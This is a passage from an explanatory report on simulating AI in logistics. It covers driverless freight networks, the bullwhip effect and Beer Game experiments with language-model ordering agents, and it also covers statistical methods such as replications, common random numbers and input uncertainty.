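If the truck can pick up another load nearby, the network saves 43 percent even when driverless miles cost as much as human-driven ones. Much of the gain therefore comes from avoiding empty trips. Human-driven trucks could achieve some of that gain by exchanging trailers at hubs too, although drivers need rest and want to get home. To measure what the driverless technology contributes, an analyst would also have to compare the driverless network with a hub network of human drivers.

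The optimiser is also given all orders for the next four weeks, which a dispatcher would not have, and it assumes fixed travel times. Its cost counts miles but excludes building the hubs. In practice, a truck that arrives three hours late may miss its next load, and the following load may also leave late. Discrete-event simulation could test the optimal plan with such delays and a limited number of loading bays at each hub. It would probably show a smaller saving.

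Some newer models do simulate the traffic. *Simulating Cognitive Smart Freight Corridors with Agent-Based Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents 1,500 trucks on 20 stretches of road, with five charging stations and four terminals. It compares a baseline corridor with two that have increasing amounts of AI control. For each set of random numbers, all three use the same roads and stations, so the infrastructure does not cause the differences between them. The measures include completed trips per hour, energy use, congestion, and how well the corridor performs during a disruption compared with normal conditions. The AI controls the corridor and the charging prices. It makes a decision every five minutes and needs only 47 millionths of a second to do so, so computing time is not an obstacle, but the time needed to collect reliable data from 1,500 trucks might be.

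Driverless trucks have moved from plans to commercial service since the Georgia Tech studies began. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the American company Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and that the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), the manufacturer Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas.

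Aurora's competitor Kodiak said in September that it had completed 93 percent of the safety case for driverless long-haul trips and expected to start them by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the state's rules repealed.

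A simulation of a national network will also overstate the savings if it assumes driverless trucks in every state while some states forbid them, because loads that cross those states still need a driver. As driverless fleets grow, researchers should also be able to replace the assumed discount of 25 to 40 percent with measured costs per mile, including remote support, sensor maintenance and trips that a human had to finish.

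## Supply chains in which AI systems place the orders

Unlike a factory, a warehouse or a fleet of trucks, a supply chain has no owner who can decide how every part of it works. A retailer decides how much to buy from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler decides how much to buy from a manufacturer. If the retailer lets an AI place its orders, the wholesaler receives a different pattern of orders and reacts to it, and that reaction affects how soon the retailer gets its goods.

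An agent-based simulation includes this reaction, but a model that held the wholesaler's orders fixed would miss it. Researchers have long used agent-based models to study how to build supplier networks and manage their risks, as Xu and colleagues describe. AI buyers are a newer subject. According to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), the company Pactum AI already automates supplier negotiations for firms such as Walmart.

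### One simulated week

In this example, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain for beer. Each firm starts with 12 cases in stock, and customers buy 4 cases a week. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. The factory needs three weeks to brew a batch. In week 5, customers start buying 8 cases a week. The program simulates that week for the retailer in five steps.

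1. **Receive.** The 4 cases ordered in week 2 arrive, so the retailer has 16.
2. **Ship.** Customers buy 8 cases, and 8 remain.
3. **Pay costs.** A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a firm owes its customer costs $1. The retailer pays $4.
4. **Forecast.** Average sales over the last five weeks were 4.8 cases, so the retailer expects 4.8 a week.
5. **Order.** The retailer wants enough for three weeks of expected sales plus 12 cases in reserve, which makes 26.4. It has 8 in stock, 8 on the way and owes nothing, so it orders the difference, 10.4, rounded to 10.

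The quantity in the last step (stock on hand, plus goods on the way, minus goods owed) is called the inventory position. A firm that orders enough each week to raise its inventory position to a target follows an *order-up-to* rule. The next table shows what happens if all four firms use the same rule and the larger order moves up the chain by one firm a week.

| Week | Firm | Order received | Cases shipped | Cost that week | Forecast | Order placed |
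|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Retailer | 8 | 8 | $4 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 6 | Wholesaler | 10 | 10 | $3 | 5.2 | 14 |
| 7 | Distributor | 14 | 14 | $1 | 6.0 | 20 |
| 8 | Factory | 20 | 16 | $4 | 7.2 | 30 |

Customers want 4 more cases a week, and three weeks later the factory starts brewing 26 more cases than usual. This happens even though no firm miscalculates or panics, because each one sees its orders rise, raises its forecast, and orders enough to replace what it shipped and build its stock up to the new target.

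In this model, an AI forecasting system can replace the fourth step, and an AI agent that places orders can replace the last two.

### The bullwhip effect

The *bullwhip effect* is the growth of order swings from one firm to the next up the supply chain. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, traces the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. They had noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders varied a good deal and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. Irregular orders force suppliers to hold more safety stock and make it hard to decide how many workers and trucks to pay for, since the largest order needs more than the average one.

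Chen and colleagues list five causes: forecasting, long lead times, ordering in batches, price promotions, and shortages, which lead buyers who expect rationing to order more than they need. An AI that improves forecasts affects only the first cause, and it can make that one worse.

The same researchers calculated the effect of forecasting in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). They considered one retailer that buys from one manufacturer and forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods. They measured the swings by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of the retailer's orders, divided by the variance of customer demand, is at least

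1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

L is the lead time, counted so that an order placed on Monday evening with L = 2 days arrives on Wednesday morning. With L = 2 and a forecast based on the last 10 periods, the bound is 1.48. Shortening the window to 5 periods raises the bound to 2.12.

To see where these numbers come from, suppose a shop normally sells 10 units a week, then sells 15 for a single week.

- With a 5-week window, the forecast rises by 1 unit. The target covers two weeks, so it rises by 2, and the shop orders 15 + 2 = 17. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 2, and the shop orders 8.
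- With a 10-week window, the forecast rises by half a unit and the shop orders 16. Ten weeks later it orders 9.

Demand deviated from its average once, by 5 units, which is 25 when squared. In the first case, orders deviated by 7 and 2 units, so their squared deviations add up to 49 + 4 = 53, which is 2.12 times the figure for demand. In the second case, they deviated by 6 and 1 units, and the total of 36 + 1 = 37 is 1.48 times the figure for demand.

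The bound holds if demand varies symmetrically around a constant average, each week's demand is independent of the last, the retailer follows an order-up-to rule, and it can return surplus goods free of charge. The general version of the formula allows demand to be correlated from week to week. Real retailers can seldom return goods for free, but Chen and colleagues report that simulations without free returns gave similar results. The bound is exact if the retailer's target is a multiple of the forecast. If the retailer also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors, orders can vary more.

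An AI forecaster that reacts to changes faster than the old software behaves like a moving average with a shorter window. It may well score better in a test on past data, especially if demand really did shift during the test period, but the retailer's supplier would then see orders with 43 percent more variance. Forecast error alone therefore doesn't show how a forecaster will affect the chain. A retailer that never changes its target stock level orders exactly what it sold, so its orders vary no more than demand. The formula describes only a moving average, though, and an AI that could tell a one-off busy week from a lasting change would react less to the busy week and might make orders vary less.

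The effect multiplies along the chain if every firm forecasts from the orders it receives. Lecture slides by Simchi-Levi, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, give the bound for a longer chain as the product of the bounds for each firm. With three firms and L = 2 for each, the variance of orders at the top of the chain is at least 3.2 times that of customer demand for a 10-period window and 9.5 times for a 5-period one. If the retailer shares its forecast and all the firms use it, these minimums fall to 2.9 and 6.3. Sharing the forecast helps more with the shorter window, where firms react faster, but it does not remove the effect.

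### The Beer Game

The four-firm chain above comes from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that business schools have used for decades. One player or small team runs each firm, and their only decision each week is how much to order. The players all try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the usual version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, but the players do not know this in advance.

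*Modeling Managerial Behavior*, John Sterman's 1989 experiment with the beer distribution game, found that players' decisions differed systematically from the best possible ones. It attributed this to misperceptions of feedback, such as forgetting about goods already on order. For example, a player who is 16 cases short might order 16, then order 16 more in each of the next two weeks because the shelf is still empty. When the first order arrives and covers the shortage, another 32 unneeded cases are still on the way.

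In a 2006 experiment, Croson and Donohue told players how customer demand varied, but the swings in orders persisted. Sharing stock levels along the chain reduced the swings but did not eliminate them, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeats the experiment with language models in place of the human players.

### Language models against student teams

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play the game from a written description. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech, reports the best-known experiment. Copies of one model ran the four firms, and the researchers repeated each set-up 30 times. Every week, each copy received its firm's stock, unfilled orders and latest delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order.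 The researchers compared the resulting costs with the average for student teams at Georgia Tech who had played the same game.

An earlier article by the team, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, reported a cost up to 67 percent lower than the students'. The 2026 paper raises the figure to 80 percent. The student baseline and the earlier result, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, did not change. The team added a smaller model from the Chinese Qwen family, which did better. (The paper gives it two names, Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in a table, so it is unclear exactly which model anyone repeating the test should use.)

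| Who places the orders | Average cost over 20 weeks | With shared demand data and a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $652 |

For the last column, a central program told all the firms what customers had bought that week, and a spending limit stopped any firm from placing huge orders. Without this help, an older model, GPT-4o mini, ran up costs of $7,093, more than twice as much as the students.

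The wording of the instructions mattered too. Long and colleagues replaced the general goal of minimising total costs with a more specific one, the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. Their table shows Qwen's cost rising by 70 percent, from $728 to $1,236, although they describe the effect on the more advanced models as negligible. A company that simulates an AI agent therefore has to test the exact instructions it plans to use.

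#### Different results from the same game

Long and colleagues also played a 25-week version repeatedly, with the same customer demand each time, to see how much the results varied from run to run.

| Set-up, 25 weeks | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
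| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a budget | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after joint training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

A company operates its supply chain only once, so the worst simulated runs matter as much as the average. Risk analysts summarise the worst runs with a measure called expected shortfall. With GPT-5 mini placing the orders, the worst run cost more than twice the average.

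Language models answer partly at random, so the same stock figures can lead to an order of 8 cases in one run and 11 in another. The difference then passes up the supply chain as a change in demand would, an effect Long and colleagues call *agent bullwhip*. In one test, customers bought 4 cases every week, but orders still varied from run to run, slightly at the retailer and widely at the distributor and factory. The variation also grew from week to week.

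In the paper's mathematical model, random variation in orders can grow quickly as it passes up the supply chain. If a firm sets its target 3 cases too high one week and corrects it the next, it orders 3 cases too many and then 3 too few, so one error disturbs two orders. Every firm upstream amplifies both and adds errors of its own. For firms that cover two weeks of demand and give the latest week a 20 percent weight in their forecasts, the model implies that random variation, measured by variance, is at least 15 times as large at the factory as at the retailer. The model assumes that the firms' errors are independent and that orders can be negative.

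Long and colleagues found that asking the model for 10 or 100 answers per decision and using the most common one left the orders varying about as much as before. They conclude that the problem lies in the model's approach to ordering, since it tends to overreact to unfilled orders and to neglect goods on the way, and choosing the most common of many similar answers does not correct this.

Two other remedies worked in the game but would be harder to use in a real chain. One was a budget that capped each firm's spending at twice total customer demand. The experimenters knew that demand, but a real firm would have to guess it, and a firm that guessed too low could not respond to a surge. The other was training Qwen on simulated games with random demand, rewarding it for low costs. This worked when one model learned from the results of all four firms, but when each firm trained its own copy on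 its own costs, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. Separate training is closer to what independent companies could do, because they rarely share their costs.

### How strong is the baseline?

The 80 percent figure depends on how the student teams performed. Long and colleagues list the cost of each of the 11 teams in the average, and the four worst account for three quarters of the total. The median team spent $1,735, and GPT-5 mini without help cost 23 percent more than that. The best team spent $695.50. Only Qwen had a lower cost, and only when it had shared demand data, with or without a budget. Its best result was 6 percent below that team's cost.

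The average is also sensitive to outliers. The researchers excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because its cost was $208,920. That was reasonable, but including the team would have raised the baseline to about $20,350 and the AI's saving to 97 percent. Long and colleagues cite research in which students and professional managers got similar results in the game. This addresses the objection that students lack experience, but a company would still want to know how the AI compares with its own planners, who have software and know the product.

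Instead of using AI, every firm in the example chain could follow a simple formula, keeping its target fixed at 24 cases so that it orders exactly what it was asked for. When customers start buying 8 cases, each firm's stock falls by 4 a week for three weeks, from 12 to zero. The larger orders then arrive, and stock stays at zero without anyone running short. Over 20 weeks, the whole chain pays $156. If orders took two weeks to reach the supplier instead of one, the firms would run short and the rule would cost about $420. Both costs are lower than those of the best AI result and the best student team.

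The rule does well partly by luck, because a reserve of 12 cases happens to suit this jump in demand. But Long and colleagues compare the language models only with people, so their results don't show whether a model is worth using instead of a formula that costs nothing to run. They noted in their earlier article that the newer models often applied an order-up-to rule themselves.

#### Language models against formulas

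*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) did include simple rules. The experiment adapts another classroom game, in which customers buy about 12 units a week, unmet orders are lost, and firms cannot spend more cash than they have. Three small models from 2026 each ran a four-firm chain for 12 weeks, with three different series of customer demand. They competed with a rule that passes on each order unchanged and an order-up-to rule that updates its forecast every week. The table shows the games without a disruption. The ratio is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

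| Who places the orders | Ratio at the retailer | Ratio at the top of the chain | Decisions to order nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass orders on | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 40.9 | 17% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 47% |

Each model also played a version in which a fire stopped the top firm's production for three weeks. Across the two versions, the chains run by language models finished with less money and stock than those run by the formulas in five of six cases, although customers still got at least 94 percent of what they ordered in every game. Much of the variation in orders came from ordering in batches. One GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, even though the game had no fixed cost per delivery that would justify ordering in bulk. The firms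 could post public messages, and the models used most of them to share orders, stock and forecasts, but orders still swung widely.

Amar then reran some games with the same customer demand. In one, the ratio at the top of the chain was 8 the first time and 134 the second, solely because of the model's randomness. Someone who ran the fire scenario only once could have concluded either that the fire greatly disturbed GPT-6 Luna's chain or that it barely mattered. Amar points out that three series of demand are too few to measure the effect of a fire, though DeepSeek's orders varied more than those of the order-up-to rule in both rounds. Larger models, or the same models allowed to reason for longer, might do better.

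In the experiment's first round, 22 of the 288 requests to DeepSeek produced no usable answer, and the program wrongly treated each one as an order of zero. These zeros made the supply chain look less stable than the model's actual decisions would have made it. This mistake is easy to repeat, so analysts have to record failed requests separately. They also have to decide what the simulation does after a failure, such as repeating last week's order, because the real system will need a fallback too.

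### Cooperation that starved the shop

In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) tested whether firms do better when their AI systems cooperate, as they might if separate decisions cause the swings. Dhar reports that cooperating AI agents did worse than a simple rule in a simulated chain of a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer over 150 days.

The baseline was an order-up-to rule with a fixed target. In another version, an AI agent at the manufacturer looked up advice in a small library of texts and placed emergency orders for its own firm. Dhar ran each version 30 times against four disruptions: a slow supplier, transport delays, a surge in demand, and the sudden loss of most of the manufacturer's stock. Both met only 11 to 12 percent of customer demand in nearly every case. The agent did better only after the loss of stock, when it met 17 percent.

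In the cooperative version, the manufacturer also ordered on behalf of the retailer, an arrangement known as vendor-managed inventory. The service level often fell below 5 percent because the program had no step that sent goods on to the retailer, so the manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the shop's shelves emptied. Dhar presents this as an emergent property of the agents' interaction, but it is a programming error. Verification, which checks that the program does what its designer meant, should have caught it before anyone drew conclusions about cooperation.

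The baseline is also doubtful, because a fixed order-up-to rule that leaves almost nine in ten customers without goods probably has its target far too low. After Dhar repaired the program and set higher targets, the chain met all demand in each of three simulated responses to the transport delays. It cost between $15,363 and $19,768, compared with $13,791 for the failing baseline. Judged on cost alone, the failing baseline would be the best policy, so a company using such a model would have to put a realistic price on a lost sale.

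The study also contains little live AI behaviour. It names no language model, and in the final experiment ordinary program code turned the retrieved texts into decisions to make the results exactly repeatable. The paper usefully illustrates how a missing step can ruin a chain, but it is weak evidence about how language models cooperate.

### How much freedom to give the agents

Trumpler and colleagues asked whether firms do better when their AI agents act more independently. They ran a 10-week Beer Game 240 times with an unnamed language model. In each run, they gave one firm's agent one of five versions of its instructions, ranging from leaving every decision to the user to acting entirely alone. The other three firms' agents kept the middle version. Each combination of firm and version ran 12 times. They used the log to score the agent from 0 to 1, with higher scores for setting more of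 its own tasks and consulting its user less often.

| Firm | Average cost | Change in cost if the score rose by 0.4 | Probability of a trend this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€78 | 17% |
| Distributor | €211 | −€84 | 3% |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€24 | 57% |
| Retailer | €157 | +€27 | 2% |

A more independent agent saved the distributor money but cost the retailer money. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that planning ahead helps firms far from the customer more because they face more uncertainty, while a retailer sees demand directly and gains more from human control.

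The design cannot support the claim about human control, because the simulated user approved every request. Consulting it never gave the agent information or stopped a bad order. The results show how the agent behaves under different instructions, but not whether a human supervisor would have helped.

The pattern is tentative. Testing four firms gives four chances of finding a trend by accident, and a common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125 for each firm, which neither the distributor nor the retailer meets. A regression that pooled all four firms did find that the effect on cost was larger for firms closer to the customer (p = 0.015). The score also depends on what happens during the run, so the causation may be reversed. An agent in trouble may ask for help more often, in which case the high cost would explain the low score.

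The chain was also short of goods throughout. Orders took at least four of the ten weeks to arrive, and the retailer met on average only 29 percent of its customers' demand. A company whose shops are normally well stocked can therefore conclude little from how the agents behaved.

### When every firm uses the same model

In the experiments by Long and colleagues and by Amar, one model ran all four firms. Real companies may unintentionally create a similar situation if they buy ordering software built on the same few language models, and their mistakes would then be similar.

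Independent ordering mistakes partly cancel. Suppose ten retailers buy from one wholesaler, and each retailer's order is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 cases. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is about 32 cases. If the correlation between any two retailers' errors is 0.5, it is about 74. If all ten make the same error, it is 100, and the wholesaler needs about three times the safety stock that independent retailers would require. A simulation that generates each retailer's errors independently would underestimate the safety stock needed when errors are correlated.

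Shared news is the most likely trigger. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) simulated a Beer Game chain in which an importer receives goods through a port. A week before a typhoon, all four firms learn that it has a 50 percent chance of closing the port for three days. Four days later, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent.

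The importer receives about 4 units a day and would lose 12 if the port closed, so a warning of a 50 percent chance that the port will close justifies about 6 extra units, held only at the importer. The simulation ran each chain with and without the warning, over 10 series of customer demand for the language models and 1,000 for the formulas, and the difference in cost is the value of the warning. The warning slightly lowered the cost for the best formula but raised the average cost for all four language models tested, significantly for two of them. The models ordered up to about four times as much extra stock as a chain whose buffer equals the expected shortage, and most of them also stocked up at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port does not supply directly. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably help any of the chains that language models ran.

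A company that tested its agent alone, with the rest of the chain behaving normally, would see its own excess stock but not the extra orders from its partners. Joo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which early shortage alerts led AI buyers of medicines to more than double their stockpiles, while total supply hardly changed. Neither experiment separates the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared news, since human buyers hoard too. Separating them would require a chain in which each firm uses a different model and all receive the same warning.

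### From the game to a real chain

The Beer Game has one product, one supplier for each firm, fixed prices and rules that never change. It is also famous, so language models' training text probably includes many explanations of the game, its jump in demand from 4 cases to 8 and the advice to count goods on the way. A model may therefore do well partly because it recognises the exercise. Analysts can test this by changing the product, the delays and the demand pattern to see whether the advantage remains. The typhoon study and Amar's experiment both departed from the standard game, and the language models did worse than simple formulas in each.

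A company also seldom controls ordering for the whole chain. It can have an AI place its own orders while its suppliers and customers go on as before. Most of these experiments had AI place the orders at all four firms, so they do not show what a single firm would gain by switching first. That firm might gain while its supplier loses, or it might gain nothing until other firms switch too.

An analyst who builds a model of the company's own chain can run the missing cases:

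- every firm orders as it does now, which is the baseline;
- the company's own orders come from a well-tuned formula;
- the company's own orders come from the AI, while its partners behave as before;
- several firms in the chain use the same AI;
- several firms use different AIs.

The second case shows whether the company needs the AI. Comparing the last two shows how much of the risk comes from sharing a model. All five cases should use the same customer demand series, and those with an AI need many runs on each series because the AI adds variation. The rules for the partners' behaviour remain the weakest part of the model. The company can estimate them from years of past orders, but its partners formed their habits while dealing with human buyers, and only a field trial would show how they respond to an AI.

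## Sampling error, unknown inputs and rare failures

A simulation study might report that an AI scheduler raises a plant's output by 2 units an hour. That figure could be wrong because the simulated weeks were unusually good by chance, because the model's inputs are estimates based on too little data, or because the AI can fail in a way that nobody has seen yet. Running the simulation more times reduces only the first source of error.

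### Why one run is not enough

Replications, which are complete runs of the same model with different random numbers, can give very different results. Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, simulated a vehicle licensing office with five clerks, where a customer arrives every minute on average and takes 4.5 minutes to serve. The average wait was 10.4 minutes on the first simulated day and 2.2 minutes on the second, although only the random numbers had changed. According to Law, analysts very often make a single run of fairly arbitrary length and treat its results as the truth.

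The remedy is to repeat the run and calculate a confidence interval for the average:

mean ± t × s/√n.

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t comes from a standard statistical table. For a 95 percent interval, t is 2.26 with ten runs and close to 2 with many. For the licensing office, 25 simulated days gave an average wait of 5.7 minutes, plus or minus 1.1. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so cutting it to a third takes nine times as many days, or 225.

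The n results have to come from separate runs, because successive waiting times within one run are correlated. A customer who waits a long time usually leaves a long queue behind, so the next customer tends to wait a long time too. *Analysis of Infinite Horizon Simulations*, a textbook chapter, simulates a single station that is busy 70 percent of the time and finds a correlation of about 0.9 between one customer's wait and the next. Putting 1,000 waits from one run into the formula would give an interval that is far too narrow.

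In the same chapter, the long-run average wait at this station is 1.63 minutes, but over ten runs the first 20 customers waited only 0.68 minutes on average, because each run began with an empty queue. To avoid this bias, analysts discard a warm-up period. One common method for choosing its length is to average the first customer's wait across all runs, then the second customer's, and so on, and plot these averages to find where the curve levels off. Discarding the first 3,000 of 10,000 customers moves the chapter's estimate from 1.57 minutes to 1.60. The intervals around both estimates include the true value, so ten runs are too few to show that the deletion helped.

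Deleting the warm-up makes sense only if the real operation runs without a break. If a line starts every shift empty, its short early queues are part of the result, and each run should simulate the whole shift. In a comparison, the warm-up also has to be long enough for the scenario that takes longer to settle. In the three-station example, the manual inspector's queue takes about six hours to build up, while the camera's settles much sooner. A one-hour warm-up would understate the waiting on the manual line and therefore the camera's benefit.

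### Using the same random numbers in both scenarios

Suppose an analyst runs the baseline and the AI scenario ten times each, and average output is 2 units an hour higher with the AI. In each scenario, the results have a standard deviation of 6. If both scenarios use the same random numbers, the analyst can subtract the results run by run, and in this example the ten differences have a standard deviation of 2.5.

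| | Same random numbers | Different random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gain | 0.79 | 2.68 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.2 to 3.8 | −3.6 to 7.6 |

If the two scenarios use different random numbers, the analyst cannot tell whether the AI helps or harms. They would need about 88 runs of each scenario, instead of ten, to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference:

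var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B).

The covariance, cov(A, B), is large when both scenarios do well or badly in the same runs. Many breakdowns in a simulated week lower output with and without the AI, so their effect largely cancels in the difference between the two. In the example, the correlation between the two scenarios is about 0.91.

*Comparing System Configurations*, a chapter from the same textbook, gives a similar example in which ten paired runs of two designs showed a difference in throughput of 2.22, plus or minus 0.39. If the runs had been independent, the same spread in each design would have given a margin of about 1.8. The chapter warns that the method widens the margin if the correlation between paired results is negative. This could happen if, for example, a random number that produces a long repair in the baseline produces a long period without breakdowns in the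 AI scenario.

Two scenarios that start from the same seed, the number from which a program generates all its random numbers, may not stay matched. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe the problem in disease models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most of these models take every random number from a single sequence. Once one scenario uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number may serve a different purpose in each, so a harmless vaccine can appear to increase the number of infections.

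The same thing can happen on a production line. Suppose both scenarios take cutting times from one list, and the camera sends part 7 back for a second cut. That cut takes the time meant for part 8, so every later part gets a different cutting time than in the baseline. Giving each station its own list doesn't help, because the shift happens within the cutting station's list.

Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers. The program moves each sequence to a fixed position at every time step, and each agent has a fixed place in the sequence. An agent then gets the same number for the same decision at the same time in both scenarios, whatever happens to the others. In some of their applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. On the production line, the equivalent is to draw all of a part's working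 times when it arrives, including one for a possible second cut. Matching works less well for language models that place orders, because their own answers vary.

Even when the interval excludes zero, the gain may be too small to justify buying the system. *Comparing System Configurations* recommends deciding beforehand what difference is too small to matter in practice. Suppose the AI pays for itself only if it adds at least 1 unit an hour. The interval from the ten runs, 0.2 to 3.8, includes values above and below 1, so the manager can't tell whether the AI would pay for itself. If the average gain and its spread stayed the same, 27 paired runs would be enough to put the whole interval above 1.

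### Inputs that nobody knows exactly

Suppose a warehouse wants an AI to read 60 delivery notes an hour. In a test, it read 190 of 200 notes correctly, or 95 percent. With so few notes, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 91 to 97 percent. Each misread note goes to a clerk, who needs ten minutes on average to correct it. The next table shows how this range of accuracy affects the clerk, assuming that mistakes arrive at random and correction times follow an exponential distribution.

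| True accuracy | Mistakes per hour | Clerk's utilisation | Average wait for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.8 | 30% | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 91% | 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |

A simulation with the accuracy set to 95 percent gives an average wait of 10 minutes. Simulating a million hours gives a very narrow interval around 10 minutes, but the test is also consistent with an average wait of 90 minutes.

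Simulation researchers call this error input uncertainty. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, split the variance of a simulation's estimate into two parts:

total variance = variance from the estimated inputs + (variance between runs)/n.

Increasing the number of runs, n, reduces only the sampling error. Uncertainty about the inputs shrinks only when the analyst collects more data about the real operation.

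Barton (2012), in *Tutorial*, shows that even a fair amount of data may not be enough for an accurate estimate. In the example, a single station is busy about 80 percent of the time and has room for 20 customers. The analyst has recorded 500 gaps between arrivals and 500 service times, and knows that both follow an exponential distribution. The estimated average number of customers still has more than a one in four chance of being wrong by over 25 percent, however long the simulation runs.

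#### Drawing the inputs, then running the model

To measure input uncertainty, analysts use a procedure with two levels:

1. Draw a plausible set of inputs. For the delivery notes, the program can pick 200 results at random from the 200 test results, returning each one before it picks the next, and count the mistakes. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
2. Run the model several times with those inputs and average the results.
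3. Repeat both steps many times, with new inputs each time.
4. Look at the spread of the averages. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of them is an approximate interval for the true result.

Five draws might contain 7, 12, 9, 15 and 10 mistakes. The waits for the clerk would then be 5, 15, 8, 30 and 10 minutes, an average of nearly 14. This average is above the 10-minute wait for 10 mistakes mainly because extra mistakes lengthen the queue more than the same number of avoided mistakes shortens it.

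Analysts who prefer Bayesian statistics replace only the first step. They start from a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about the accuracy before the test, update it with the test results, and draw from the updated distribution.

If the program makes only a few runs per set of inputs, the averages for different sets also differ by chance, so their spread overstates the input uncertainty. When two scenarios are compared, inputs common to both, such as the breakdown rate of the old machines, should take the same drawn value in each. Much of the uncertainty about them then cancels, just as much of the random variation between runs cancels when both scenarios use the same random numbers. The AI's error rate appears only in the AI scenario, so uncertainty about it doesn't cancel.

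Song and colleagues describe a case where the procedure could have changed a decision. A fast-food chain considers replacing the person who takes drive-through orders at each restaurant with a shared pool of remote agents. It wants the average wait for a greeting to be under 1.5 seconds. With four agents for seven restaurants, 1,000 runs gave an average of 0.99 seconds, plus or minus 0.04, which appeared to meet the target. The researchers then drew 80 sets of inputs and ran the model 125 times with each. With input uncertainty included, the margin grew to 0.63 seconds, and the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.62 seconds, extending past the target.

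The procedure also shows which input needs better measurement. Order-taking times accounted for 91 percent of the input uncertainty because the model used only 150 of them. The 2,354 recorded gaps between customers accounted for about 8 percent. The researchers had generated the data from a process in which an order takes 90 seconds on average, but the 150 recorded times averaged 84.8 seconds, so the simulated agents worked slightly too fast. Adding more order-taking times made it clearer that the average wait might exceed 1.5 seconds, and the researchers suggest considering a fifth agent.

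AI deployments are especially prone to this imbalance because a company has few test results for a system it has not yet installed. For the warehouse, another 600 test notes would improve the estimate more than any number of extra simulation runs. If the AI read 760 of 800 notes correctly, the interval for its accuracy would narrow to about 93.3 to 96.3 percent, and the range of plausible waits for the clerk would narrow to between 6 and 21 minutes.

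#### Sensitivity analysis

The two-level procedure needs data to draw each input from. Some inputs have no data, such as the share of an AI's flags that staff will act on. The analyst can then use sensitivity analysis, which means varying an input over a range and recording how the result changes.

In the warehouse, if corrections take 10 percent longer, the average wait for the clerk rises from 10 minutes to 13.4. If the AI makes 10 percent more mistakes, the wait rises to 12.2 minutes. If both happen, it rises to 16.8 minutes, a larger increase than the other two combined. Analysts who change only one input at a time miss this combined effect.

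An input adds much uncertainty to a result only if the result depends on it and the analyst knows it poorly. The wait responds more strongly to the correction time than to the error rate, but the error rate can still add more uncertainty. If the warehouse has timed thousands of corrections, it knows the average to within a percent or two, whereas the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent.

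Sensitivity analysis is most useful when it finds the value at which the decision changes. If the warehouse can accept an average wait of half an hour, the AI must read at least 92.5 percent of notes correctly. The results from the 200 test notes don't rule out a lower accuracy, but 760 correct out of 800 would practically rule it out.

#### Errors that the interval leaves out

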